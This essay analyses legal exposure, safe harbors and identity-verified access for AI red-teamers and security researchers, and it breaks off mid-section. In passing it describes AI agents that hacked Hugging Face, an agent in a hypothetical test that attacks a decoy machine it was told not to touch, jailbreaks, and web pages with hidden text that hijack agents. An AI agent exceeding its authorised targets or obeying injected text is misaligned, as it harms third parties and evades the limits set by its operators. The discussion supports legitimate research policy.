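Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models at a hearing on 30 September 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and other companies had disclosed similar incidents. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill by the next day, as Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that the Senate had taken it further.

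*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a news report from Taiwan, describes the main terms of the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA. An operator would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both state attorneys general and the US attorney general could bring cases.

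Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan slightly differently, as making users liable for "reckless deployment". The difference could matter a great deal to a red-teamer. People act recklessly when they know about a serious risk and ignore it, and a red-teamer knows the risk better than most because she runs the agent to see whether it will misbehave. If it escaped from her test network and damaged a stranger's server, the argument would be about whether she had isolated it properly. A rule requiring proof that she knew the agent would cause the damage would protect her better.

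The bill could also weaken a protection she has now. The Justice Department's policy of not charging good-faith security research guides federal prosecutors, but it wouldn't bind a state attorney general. The duty on developers would give them another reason to refuse requests for attack code.

The bill's chances are doubtful. Hawley's position conflicts with that of the White House and much of his party, and most of the other Republicans on the subcommittee stressed competition with China. The day before the hearing, AI executives had signed a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump called "morally binding".

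Another Senate proposal, a draft bill that CyberScoop described in June, would require companies offering agents to link each one to the identity of its human operator. If Congress passed both bills, investigators would know whose agent had caused the damage and could charge that person. The draft is aimed at consumer tasks such as shopping, so it might not cover a tester's own experimental agent.

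### What a verified name changes

Verification's clearest effect is to make bans harder to get around. A tester whose account was tied only to an email address and a credit card could open another with new ones. Because OpenAI lets each person verify only once, someone who loses a verified account there can't simply start again. As an invented example, suppose each project carries a 1 percent chance of a ban. If a ban costs the tester $300 in lost fees and time, the expected loss is $3. If it shuts her out of the models she studies for a living and costs her $30,000 in work, the expected loss is $300, even though bans are no more common. There is no public evidence that AI companies share lists of banned people, but passport numbers would make sharing them easier.

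A name makes a contract or copyright claim easier to bring, because a company can't readily serve a lawsuit on an email address. The claim itself is no stronger, since the company would still have to prove a loss for breach of contract, or persuade a court that section 1201 covers a jailbreak.

A name on file also saves prosecutors time, though they could often find the account holder anyway through her payment details or network address. They would still have to prove that she was the one using the account and knew her access was unauthorised. Her name matters more in cases involving abuse images, because there may be little left to dispute once prosecutors have shown that she knowingly asked for them. A company may include identifying details in its report to the national center, so the police could receive her legal name along with the image.

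Testers can lose access because of their nationality, which an email address doesn't reveal. Poireault reported in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the June 2026 order in effect barred everyone who wasn't a US national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off all users. If it had had a passport on file for each of them, it could have kept the models available to American testers and cut off only their foreign colleagues.

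A foreign tester living in the United States could also worry about her visa. Under immigration law, officials can refuse entry without a conviction if they have reasonable grounds to believe someone is coming to break laws on espionage, sabotage or the export of technology. A log full of requests for attack code could look suspicious to an official who has little time and no duty to call an expert. No reported immigration case appears to have depended on someone's AI prompts, so this risk is hypothetical for now.

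A real name also makes it easier to identify a tester's employer, even if she does her testing from a personal account at weekends. An AI company could complain to her university or manager instead of suing her. In Doe and Whittaker's survey, some people retracted their work because their employer made the decision. An employer may give in when the researcher would have been willing to fight, especially if the employer buys services from the AI company.

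Finally, a stored log could be used against a tester years later. The US Constitution forbids Congress to punish conduct that was legal at the time, so the Hawley-Murphy bill couldn't make last year's test a crime, but the log of that test could still be evidence in a case about a later one. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told CyberScoop that after several incidents AI companies can no longer claim they don't know their agents can hack. A prosecutor could say the same of a tester whose 2026 log shows an agent leaving its test network. If another of her agents did so in 2028 and caused damage, the 2026 log would help prove that she knew the risk.

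### How a name can clear a tester

The same log can help her if she is accused of hacking. What she knew about her permission is central to such a case, and a contract in her name that lists the machines she is allowed to attack is good evidence. The contract helps much less if she used an anonymous account, because she must first prove that the account was hers.

A name also lets a company's reviewer connect a user's requests with other things that person has done. Forty requests for attack code may look like security research if the same person sent in a bug report two days later. Giving the company a passport before asking for an exploit also suggests that the user wasn't trying to hide, but this is weak evidence because the account may be stolen.

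These benefits depend on a person reviewing the tester's history. An automated filter may suspend an account after a certain number of blocked prompts without checking that history. A name on file also does little to protect testers whose work involves abuse images, because even a well-documented honest purpose may not be a defence.

### One test from login to publication

Suppose a Brazilian researcher at an American university wants to know whether a commercial AI agent will obey limits on what it may attack. She sets up five of her own computers, one of them a decoy, and plans to tell the agent that it may attack only the other four.

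She starts by verifying her account with her passport. The company's vendor now holds her name and nationality, but nothing about her research. If the government restricts the model to Americans, she loses access at this point, whatever she intended to do with it.

Next she tells the agent to break into four computers, stating that she owns them and that her university has approved the test. An attacker could type the same words, but the university's files will confirm hers, and the date on the log will show that she wrote them before anyone accused her.

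The agent behaves properly 22 times and attacks the decoy on the 23rd run. A filter flags the account. Her name matters most here, because the company now has a series of hacking attempts from an identified person and hasn't yet heard from her. Her explanation is near the top of the log, so a reviewer who sees only the flagged part will miss it and see an agent attacking a computer that its user had placed off limits. If the reviewer bans her, she can't verify a new account, so she can't check whether the result was a fluke.

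She is lucky and keeps her account. She reports the flaw the next day, and the company finds the matching prompts within minutes. The report links her more firmly to the log, but it also gives the company a reason to believe her. Depending on the company's agreements with the government, officials may learn of the finding too.

She waits 90 days, a usual period for the company to fix the problem, and then publishes a paper under her own name. By then the identity record reveals little about her that readers don't already know. The log still contains material she left out, such as clumsy early attempts and a question she asked at two in the morning about hiding the agent's traffic. A hostile reader could present these as evidence of bad intent, but her paper and the company's reply would explain them. She would have been worse off if she had lost her nerve after the 23rd run and said nothing,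 because the company would have had her name, her passport and a log of an attack, but no report explaining its purpose.

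## Safe harbors for AI and security researchers

The Brazilian researcher kept her account by luck. With a safe harbor, she would have known in advance which rules to follow and what protection she would get for following them. An AI company can offer a safe harbor as a promise, prosecutors can offer one as a policy on whom they charge, and a legislature can write one into law. A law is harder to undo than a promise the company can rewrite overnight, because repeal takes a vote. Most safe harbors deal with lawsuits or criminal charges, and hardly any with the stored record of what a tester typed.

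### The 2024 proposal

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues published draft wording for two promises that AI companies could make. Under one of them, the legal safe harbor, a company would not sue or threaten anyone who did good-faith research under its disclosure rules. It would treat the research as "authorized" under the hacking law, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any of its own terms that forbade the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would "take steps to make known" that she had acted in good faith.

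The proposal's abstract refers to "indemnifying" safety research, which usually means covering someone's losses, but the draft wording contains no promise to pay. If a third party sued a tester, the AI company would provide a supportive letter, but the tester would still have to find a lawyer.

The technical safe harbor deals with account suspensions. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts engaged in good-faith research, offer a transparent appeal, and restore any account it had suspended wrongly. It also couldn't restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests. An automatic filter could still have locked the Brazilian researcher out after her 23rd run, but she could have appealed to regain access. This promise is probably worth more to most testers than the legal one, because they are much more likely to be banned than sued.

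In return, a researcher would test only the systems the company had listed, avoid disrupting the service or harming its users, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If she came across other people's data, she would have to stop, report it at once and delete her copies. The Brazilian researcher's question about hiding her agent's traffic broke none of these rules, though a suspicious reviewer might have taken it as a sign of bad faith.

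In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of a legal safe harbor was to end this discretion. Under their proposal, a court could judge researchers afterwards by their conduct. To handle account suspensions more quickly, they suggested that a university or non-profit could approve researchers in advance, as the University of Michigan did for outside access to Meta's social media data, or that independent reviewers could hear appeals.

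An open letter published at the same time made both requests. Its signatories hoped that independent review would prevent "counterproductive account suspensions" and ease the concern that companies were choosing their own evaluators, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* (2024), a talk to other AI safety researchers, Longpre said that about 350 researchers had signed, and that people without connections at the leading companies feared spoiling their chances of a job there. A safe harbor can't do much about that fear, because no company will promise to hire someone who has embarrassed it.

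The leading AI companies had already made a looser promise at the White House in July 2023, when they pledged to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists judged that few of them had kept it.

### HackerOne's framework

Longpre and many of the same colleagues followed up in March 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper with 34 authors. In Longpre and Appel's summary of the paper, a company should promise not to take legal action against a researcher unless it has evidence that the researcher broke its rules. This would help testers whose good faith nobody can prove or disprove.

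The 2025 paper also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to receive reports of flaws and pass them on. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and a promise from one company doesn't bind the rest. With the center, a tester wouldn't have to negotiate with each company. But the center would also send some reports to government agencies, and the standard report form has fields for timestamps and the steps that reproduce the flaw. Those details would make it easier to match even an anonymous report to a verified account.

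HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, took part in the workshop behind that paper (Cohen and Sherrets, *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*). In January 2026 it released a ready-made safe harbor that any of its customers can adopt for their AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). The operative text, HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, covers tests for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which includes tests for racial bias as well as for ways to steal data.

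A company that adopts the statement agrees to "not bring legal action against you or report you" for good-faith research. The promise not to report researchers goes further than the 2024 draft and is the closest any of these texts comes to restricting what a company does with a tester's record. The company also exempts the research from conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis".

The statement makes no direct promise about accounts. A tester could argue that a company can't fairly ban her for breaking a rule it has waived, but she would have to make that argument after losing access. The statement also covers only research "reported to us while this program is active". Someone who tests for a month and finds nothing to report, or whose account is closed before she finishes, may not be covered.

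HackerOne's customer guide, *Safe Harbor*, says a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith, and shouldn't withdraw protection afterwards, but the statement that companies adopt includes neither principle. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for conventional security research by default in new programmes, but customers have to opt in to the AI version.

### What AI companies have promised

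Anthropic runs its bug bounty through HackerOne, but the policy it published there in May 2026 is in its own wording. Under that policy, Anthropic will not take legal action over research if it decides, "in our sole determination", that the tester made a good-faith effort to follow the rules. Longpre and colleagues objected to much the same discretion two years earlier. The field for HackerOne's AI safe harbor is blank in the policy record, which doesn't settle whether Anthropic has adopted it.

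This programme covers flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code, and jailbreaks are "out of scope". Anthropic asks people to email jailbreaks to a separate address, but the policy doesn't make clear whether the safe harbor extends to them, so a red-teamer can't count on it. Anthropic also asks researchers not to disclose a flaw until it gives them written permission, and it sets no deadline for doing so.

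Under the policy, Anthropic promises to keep a researcher's name and contact details private without her consent, "unless required by lawful legal process, law, or court order". It also claims the right to share the contents of her report with third parties as needed to fix the flaw. Her technique could therefore reach other companies without her name, but a subpoena could force Anthropic to identify her.

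If Anthropic changes the policy, the old version still applies to flaws that researchers have already disclosed, but a tester halfway through a project has no such assurance.

In 2024, OpenAI went further than most companies. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, it extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues found the limits of those phrases unclear. For example, an artist or a student working in her spare time could reasonably be unsure whether her research counts as academic.

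In March 2026, OpenAI launched a bounty for safety problems, such as hidden text on a web page that hijacks a user's AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks are again out of scope, except in occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk, to which researchers must apply. According to SecurityWeek, the programme follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty, with several additions. Out-of-scope findings earn no reward, but a separate safe harbor may still permit the research, so testers have to read several documents to find out whether their work is allowed. OpenAI also invites reports on ways to evade its bans, although it is hard for researchers to study these methods without evading a ban themselves.

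Other companies' policies also have gaps. In 2024 Cohere permitted "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" but made no explicit legal promise. IBM's (2025) safe harbor covers security research that avoids harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM". A company could argue that an embarrassing finding harms it, which is the kind of argument the 2024 draft was meant to rule out.

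CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of their own research programmes. In the same month, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, still called for protection against lawsuits and suspensions. It noted that companies could offer most of this protection by contract without waiting for a law.

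### The Justice Department's charging policy

In 2022, the Department of Justice adopted its first policy against charging good-faith security researchers. According to Legal News (2022), federal prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. If that section advises against the charge, they must inform the Deputy Attorney General and, in some cases, get approval. Someone who looks for flaws to extort a device's owner is not acting in good faith under the policy, even if they call it research.

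The DOJ's revised CFAA charging policy protects more people than any company's promise, since researchers don't have to join a programme. But it only guides prosecutors' discretion and doesn't change the law. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that researchers can't treat the policy as a firm assurance and that it has no effect on civil lawsuits.

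The policy also fits AI testing imperfectly, because its definition of good-faith research refers to "a security flaw or vulnerability", and a model that gives worse medical advice in Swahili doesn't obviously have one. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI and decided to write its own framework when it received none. The gap may matter less than it seems, because ordinary prompting of a model one has paid to use is probably not hacking.

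More recent federal proposals protect companies rather than the people who test them. In November 2026 the White House's AI task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report flaws and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A bank that reported a flaw could then expect leniency from its regulator, but the proposal would not protect the freelancer who found the flaw and told the bank.

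### The Copyright Office's decision

Every three years the US Copyright Office recommends temporary exemptions from section 1201, the ban on bypassing digital locks. In October 2024 it rejected a request to exempt "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. The Office reasoned that researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) noted that the Office had to follow the statute's legal and evidentiary requirements, and that Congress or other agencies might take up wider issues.

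The Copyright Office's reasoning helped researchers more than the result did. The Office stated that neither using jailbreak prompts to get past a model's safeguards nor opening a new account after a ban violates section 1201 by itself. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called this "actually good news". *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA* (Alger, 2024) reported that the Hacking Policy Council, which the Center runs, had repeatedly asked for the clarification. A court doesn't have to adopt the Office's reading, but a company suing over a jailbreak would have to explain why the Office was wrong.

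Boucher, a tester with a suspended account, had written to the Office about this problem. Boucher worried about liability for getting around the suspension and was now "extremely reluctant" to do similar red-teaming on any platform where the same problem might arise. This is one person's account, but it is a rare first-hand description of an AI tester holding back for legal reasons.

The Office's answer should have reassured Boucher about the law. But it would be little practical help to someone whose verified account OpenAI had closed, because that person couldn't verify a second one.

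The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sorts the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. The Office's summary identifies only the class on repairing software, so it is unclear from the summary whether there is a new request on AI research. Supporters' evidence is due by 7 December 2026 and opponents' by 22 February 2027. The Office plans to recommend renewing every current exemption except one on medical device repair, so the existing exemption for security research should survive. New exemptions would take effect in October 2027 at the earliest.

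### Belgium and Portugal

Belgium protects security researchers by statute, whereas American prosecutors do so by policy. Since February 2023, people have been allowed to look for flaws in a Belgian organisation's systems without its permission, provided they don't intend to defraud or do harm and do no more than they need to show that a flaw exists. Under the current version, adopted with the 2024 cybersecurity law, they must send a brief notice to the organisation and to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, a state agency, within 24 hours of finding a flaw. A full report is due within 72 hours, and they may not publish without the agency's agreement.

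Researchers who keep to the Belgian rule's conditions do not commit the main computer crimes, and a company can't block a test by ignoring their request. This would have helped the independent researchers in Gamero-Garrido and colleagues' experiment, who asked for permission and almost never got an answer.

Portugal amended its cybercrime law in December 2025. A researcher there escapes punishment if her only aim is to find flaws she didn't create and improve security by disclosing them. She must immediately report the flaws to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and within ten days of the repair she must delete any data she obtained. The law forbids phishing, malware and attacks that disrupt a service. It also forbids any financial gain beyond normal professional pay, which leaves some doubt about whether it protects an amateur who collects a bug bounty.

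Both laws concern flaws in information systems, and it is uncertain whether a Belgian or Portuguese judge would count a jailbreak as one. Each law protects researchers only from charges in its own country's courts, but the most capable commercial models mostly run on American companies' servers. Neither law stops a company from closing a researcher's account.

The Belgian and Portuguese laws, unlike the American policy, protect researchers only if they report to the state. EU law softens this by requiring each member state to let people report flaws anonymously to a designated national body. An anonymous reporter who later faced charges would have to show that the report was hers, so she would need to keep proof of sending it.

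### Britain and the EU code

Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 has no defence for research in the public interest. In early 2025 ministers resisted an attempt in the House of Lords to add one, partly because police and prosecutors were concerned that criminals would exploit it. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and report flaws within set safeguards. A defence would apply only after a prosecution had begun, so a researcher might still have her computers seized and endure considerable stress before she could use it.

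In November 2025 the British government also proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate images of child sexual abuse. Without this authorisation, a tester commits a crime if the model produces such an image. The safe harbor depends on who the tester is, so the government has to know her organisation's name in advance. That seems hard to avoid with material so harmful, but it leaves independent testers as exposed to prosecution as before.

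The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, protects some outside testers against lawsuits and bans. Companies that accept its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models and not to retaliate, legally or technically, over the evaluators' tests or published findings. The evaluators must respect users' data, avoid dangerous uses and follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days.

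However, the company chooses these evaluators according to criteria it publishes. A hobbyist who finds a jailbreak through her own account has no claim under the code. The code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

### The protections compared

The table assumes that the tester has met every condition of the protection in question.

| Protection | Stops a ban? | Stops a civil suit? | Stops a prosecution? | Stops a demand for records? | Stops later use for another purpose? |
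|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal, if a company adopted it in full | Mostly, with appeal and reinstatement | Yes, by that company | No, but the company would vouch for her | No | No |
| HackerOne's AI statement | Not expressly | Yes, by the adopting company | No, but the company won't report her | No | Only by barring the company from reporting her |
| Anthropic's bug bounty policy | No | Yes, if Anthropic accepts her good faith | No | No | Partly, since sharing her name needs consent or a legal requirement |
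| Justice Department policy | No | No | Usually, for federal hacking charges | No | No |
| Copyright Office's 2024 reasoning | No | Weakens a section 1201 claim | Weakens a section 1201 charge | No | No |
| Belgian and Portuguese statutes | No | Not reliably | Yes, for the computer crimes they list | No | No |
| British authorised testing | No | No | Yes, for the authorised images | No | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for chosen evaluators | Yes, by companies that signed | No | No | No |

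An American tester whose AI provider had adopted the 2024 proposal in full would also benefit from the Justice Department's policy and the Copyright Office's reasoning. Together, these would protect her fairly well against a ban, a lawsuit and a federal hacking charge, but she would have no more protection than any other customer against a subpoena for her name.

No company could promise to refuse a valid subpoena, so some of the blanks in the table are unavoidable. But a company could, for example, promise to tell testers about legal demands for their data where the law allows it, as OpenAI already does for its users, or to contest broad demands that include known researchers. Disclose.io's template clause, *Safe Harbor*, commits a company not to "initiate or support legal action" over accidental, good-faith violations. A lawyer could argue that volunteering a tester's logs to a prosecutor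 counts as support.

### When the state already has the record

If a federal agency keeps its own copy of verified users' names and prompts, a company's promise not to report a tester gives her little protection, because the agency already has her prompts. The agency also doesn't need to subpoena the company for them, so her lawyer can't ask the company to fight a subpoena. If she made forty requests for attack code, the company may have concluded that they were honest research, but the agency's copy might not include that conclusion.

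The Justice Department's policy would still apply, but only to the decision to charge her. Agents could read her prompts, question her employer or open an investigation without breaching it. They could also pass the file to officials who decide on visas, security clearances or government contracts, and the policy doesn't govern those decisions.

A record can also remain after the government withdraws the policy that protected the researcher from prosecution. The usual time limit for federal charges is five years. If a researcher ran a legally doubtful test in January 2027 and a new attorney general withdrew the policy in 2029, prosecutors would have until January 2032 to charge her. The constitutional ban on retroactive punishment probably wouldn't help her, because the policy never made the conduct legal. She could argue that she had relied on the policy, but she would already be facing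 charges.

The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how federal agencies share records about individuals. It allows sharing for law enforcement and for "routine uses," which an agency must announce in advance but can define broadly. It covers only citizens and permanent residents, so it wouldn't protect the Brazilian researcher if she were in the US on a temporary visa.

A stronger statute could forbid officials to use research records against the researcher, with exceptions for a short list of serious crimes. US census law, which bars officials from using people's answers against them, is a precedent. But Congress suspended the census's confidentiality in 1942, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, D.C., who had answered the 1940 census under the earlier rules. A later law could likewise remove the protection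 from research records already collected, so researchers also have reason to want those records deleted.

### Would attackers hide behind a safe harbor?

Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbor wouldn't increase misuse, even though an attacker could claim to be a researcher and demand protection. They say protection depends on what a person did, judged afterwards, so someone who stole data or never reported the flaw wouldn't qualify.

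The reply works well for lawsuits, since a court can wait for the facts, but it is less convincing for account bans. A company bans an account partly to stop an attack in progress, and a judgment three weeks later comes too late for a hospital whose network is down. Some attackers may also be able to produce documents that suggest good faith, like the extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties.

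The 2024 draft would allow a company to suspend an account at once, hear the tester's explanation and then reinstate her if she was honest. She would lose some days of work, and the company would lose only the power to ban her permanently without hearing her explanation. This poses a much smaller risk to the public than exempting researchers from the filters altogether.

### Who settles a dispute over good faith?

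Companies have some reason to want the final decision on whether a researcher keeps safe-harbor protection. They see the logs, know what damage the test did, and may have to act within minutes. But they also have a stake in the decision, especially if the finding is embarrassing. A researcher might publish after 90 days because a flaw is still unfixed, and the company might call that irresponsible. Under Anthropic's policy, she would have published without the required written confirmation, and Anthropic would decide whether she had forfeited her protection.

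HackerOne advises the two sides to try to agree and, if they can't, to look to best practices in the field, but it doesn't name anyone to decide which practice is best. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests tying safe harbors to standards from an independent oversight body, which would at least give both sides the same text to argue from. A panel that included outside researchers could apply those standards faster than a court, though a company would have to agree in advance to accept the panel's decisions.

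### Conditions that require a name

A safe harbor can require the identification that researchers fear. Anthropic's bounty hunters must open their test accounts with a HackerOne email address and attach their HackerOne username to every request. The username can be a pseudonym, but it links all of a tester's work. Participants also can't be on a US sanctions list or live in a sanctioned country, which is difficult to check without knowing who and where they are.

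Longpre argues that the conditions in the 2024 proposal don't protect malicious use because they are verifiable. Verifying them requires examining what the tester did. The more carefully a company judges conduct afterwards, the more of the tester's prompts it has to keep. A researcher who wants protection from a lawsuit therefore ends up with a longer record that could be subpoenaed.

Intermediaries can reduce this problem. Under the 2024 proposal, a university could hold the keys to a model and authorise its own researchers. The university would be responsible for any misuse the company traced to it, so the company wouldn't need each researcher's passport. The university would still know who the researchers were, but it would have less reason than the company to resent their findings. This wouldn't help testers without an institution unless a non-profit agreed to vouch for them.

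In American aviation, pilots can prove that they reported a mistake without their identity staying attached to the report. Since 1976, they have reported mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them, instead of to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, which can. NASA removes the identifying details from the report and returns a dated slip to the pilot. If the regulator later learns of the mistake some other way, a pilot who filed within ten days can produce the slip and usually avoid a fine or suspension, provided the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident.

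An AI tester could use a slip like the one pilots use to prove that she had reported a jailbreak before anyone accused her. If she had a verified account, the slip would protect her less well than it protects pilots, because the AI company would still have her prompts under her legal name.

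## Verified access and ways to keep less data

Identity checks can enable research as well as deter it. A security researcher writing on AppSec Santa (2026), a website about software security, described how Claude blocked their work one morning and Anthropic approved them for less restricted use that afternoon. If enough researchers gain access this way, checks could enable more research than they prevent.

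### What security researchers get

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber now has two, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

| Tier | Who can apply | What they must show | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration, and a description of their work | Help with malware analysis and confirming flaws |
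| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also a security track record and background checks | Help with penetration tests and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems | Help with testing power grids or interbank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity or details of the organisation, and intended use | Fewer refusals from some GPT-6 models |
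| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Details of the organisation and its security work | Fewer refusals from the strongest models, and special security models |

Anthropic puts individual applicants through its usual identity check and aims to answer within two days. OpenAI requires a paid plan and a physical security key (a small device used to log in) in addition to an identity check. According to Biometric Update, that check includes a government document and a "know-your-customer" check like those banks run on new clients.

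Exploit writing falls under Anthropic's Red Team tier, which is closed to individuals. The researcher who made forty requests for an exploit could submit her passport, join Defense Access and still be refused. Registering a one-woman company would help only if the company had an accepted credential, such as recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. Without one, a small firm must have been registered for a year and have at least two certified testers and evidence of recent work.

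Both companies designed these tiers for work on software and networks. Anthropic's list of permitted work doesn't include testing Claude's own safeguards, and its usage policy still applies in full. A red-teamer who tests the model itself may therefore gain nothing from verification.

Anthropic requires everyone in its programme to accept data retention, except organisations that already have an exemption. A large bank might get help with exploits without Anthropic keeping any of its prompts, while a freelancer has to let Anthropic keep a log. OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days by default, and joining Daybreak doesn't change that.

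### Access for biologists

OpenAI offers less restricted help with biology only to organisations. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply. The research must also fit the institution's mission. The institution must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, compensate OpenAI if a breach of the terms leads to a third-party claim, and name someone to oversee access.

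A virologist's university therefore has to monitor how she uses the model, and it has a financial reason to turn down an unusual project that OpenAI might have allowed. A retired virologist working alone can't apply for access.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can apply for access to that model through a separate verification programme, which keeps data for 30 days by default. Approval for security work doesn't loosen Anthropic's biology filters. Neither company's security or biology programme covers scholars of extremism.

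### What the programmes have found

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which reports that about 50 partners, using an early model called Claude Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in roughly a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

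Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model estimated that 6,202 of the flaws it found were serious. Outside security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094, or 62 percent, were real and serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it instead of releasing details. Anthropic says most maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day repair period, some were overloaded, and publishing details sooner would help attackers. This explanation is reasonable, and the checkers found that only about 9 percent of the flaws they examined weren't real. But outsiders can't check the partners'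 total of 10,000 flaws.

By May 2026, OpenAI had extended verified access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Quartz (2026), and its code-scanning tool had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 serious flaws.

### Who can't get in

Glasswing started with organisations that Anthropic chose. Anthropic added about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, which is hard for a freelancer to do.

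Anonymous testers can't join the verification programmes. People who publish under a pseudonym have a further problem, because Anthropic asks applicants to make sure the name on their evidence matches the person it is verifying. A bug-bounty hunter with ten years of credits under a nickname would have to link that nickname to her passport before she could use the credits as evidence.

Access also depends on location and nationality. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. After the first American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in June, DIGIT reported that Anthropic was still working with officials to extend it to other domestic and international partners. Anthropic also works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access, so officials can learn who has applied.

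No published rule excludes critics of either company, and there appears to be no public case of a company rejecting someone for criticism. But a rejected critic would struggle to find out whether criticism was the reason. One of OpenAI's criteria is an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", and its support staff can't explain or overrule a failed check. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user of OpenAI's forum described being refused after passing Persona's check, although Anthropic had accepted them instantly. The user suspected a bug. OpenAI has also admitted removing some individuals' access after its own error, and it asked them to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

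### Why the figures don't count the people who stayed away

A company can count the people it admits, but not those who gave up when asked for a passport or never applied. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 independent testers use a model that starts to require a passport for security work. That year, 300 of them verify their identity and each complete two extra projects because the model refuses fewer requests. Another 150, who each used to complete four projects a year, stop. The public gains 600 projects and loses 600 others, but the company can truthfully announce 300 new members and 600 extra projects, just as it could if nobody had stopped.

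The number of flaws found has the same weakness. Glasswing's partners were mostly searching their own software, so they had little reason to fear being logged. They were also using a much stronger model, which probably explains most of the increase. Increased funding can also hide the number of people leaving a field, as it did in biodefence after the anthrax letters. Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, reports that OpenAI is subsidising access, training and support on a scale that would probably increase use even if the identity check put many people off.

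The companies could publish how many people started an application and abandoned it at the identity check. That figure would miss people who never started one, but it would be more informative than the number admitted.

### Letting an institution vouch

A university or independent body can check researchers so that the AI company doesn't have to. Anthropic already does something similar for scientists' subscriptions by verifying the head of a laboratory, who then adds the other members. That offer is a discount and doesn't loosen Claude's restrictions, but verified access could work the same way.

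The company would know that a request came from, say, member 14 of an approved laboratory, but only the university would know who that was. If member 14 tried to build a weapon, investigators could ask the university for the name. The arrangement would protect members' identities much less in a laboratory with only three members.

Having universities vouch for researchers would also make those researchers more dependent on their university. Park and Thomas's interviews with security researchers suggest that a university's lawyers may protect the university before the researcher. Independent testers would need another body to vouch for them, perhaps a professional association that reviewed the flaws they had reported in the past. That body would have to pay for the checks and accept some blame when an attacker fooled it, so it might become as cautious as the companies.

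### Deleting prompts sooner, or leaving them with the customer

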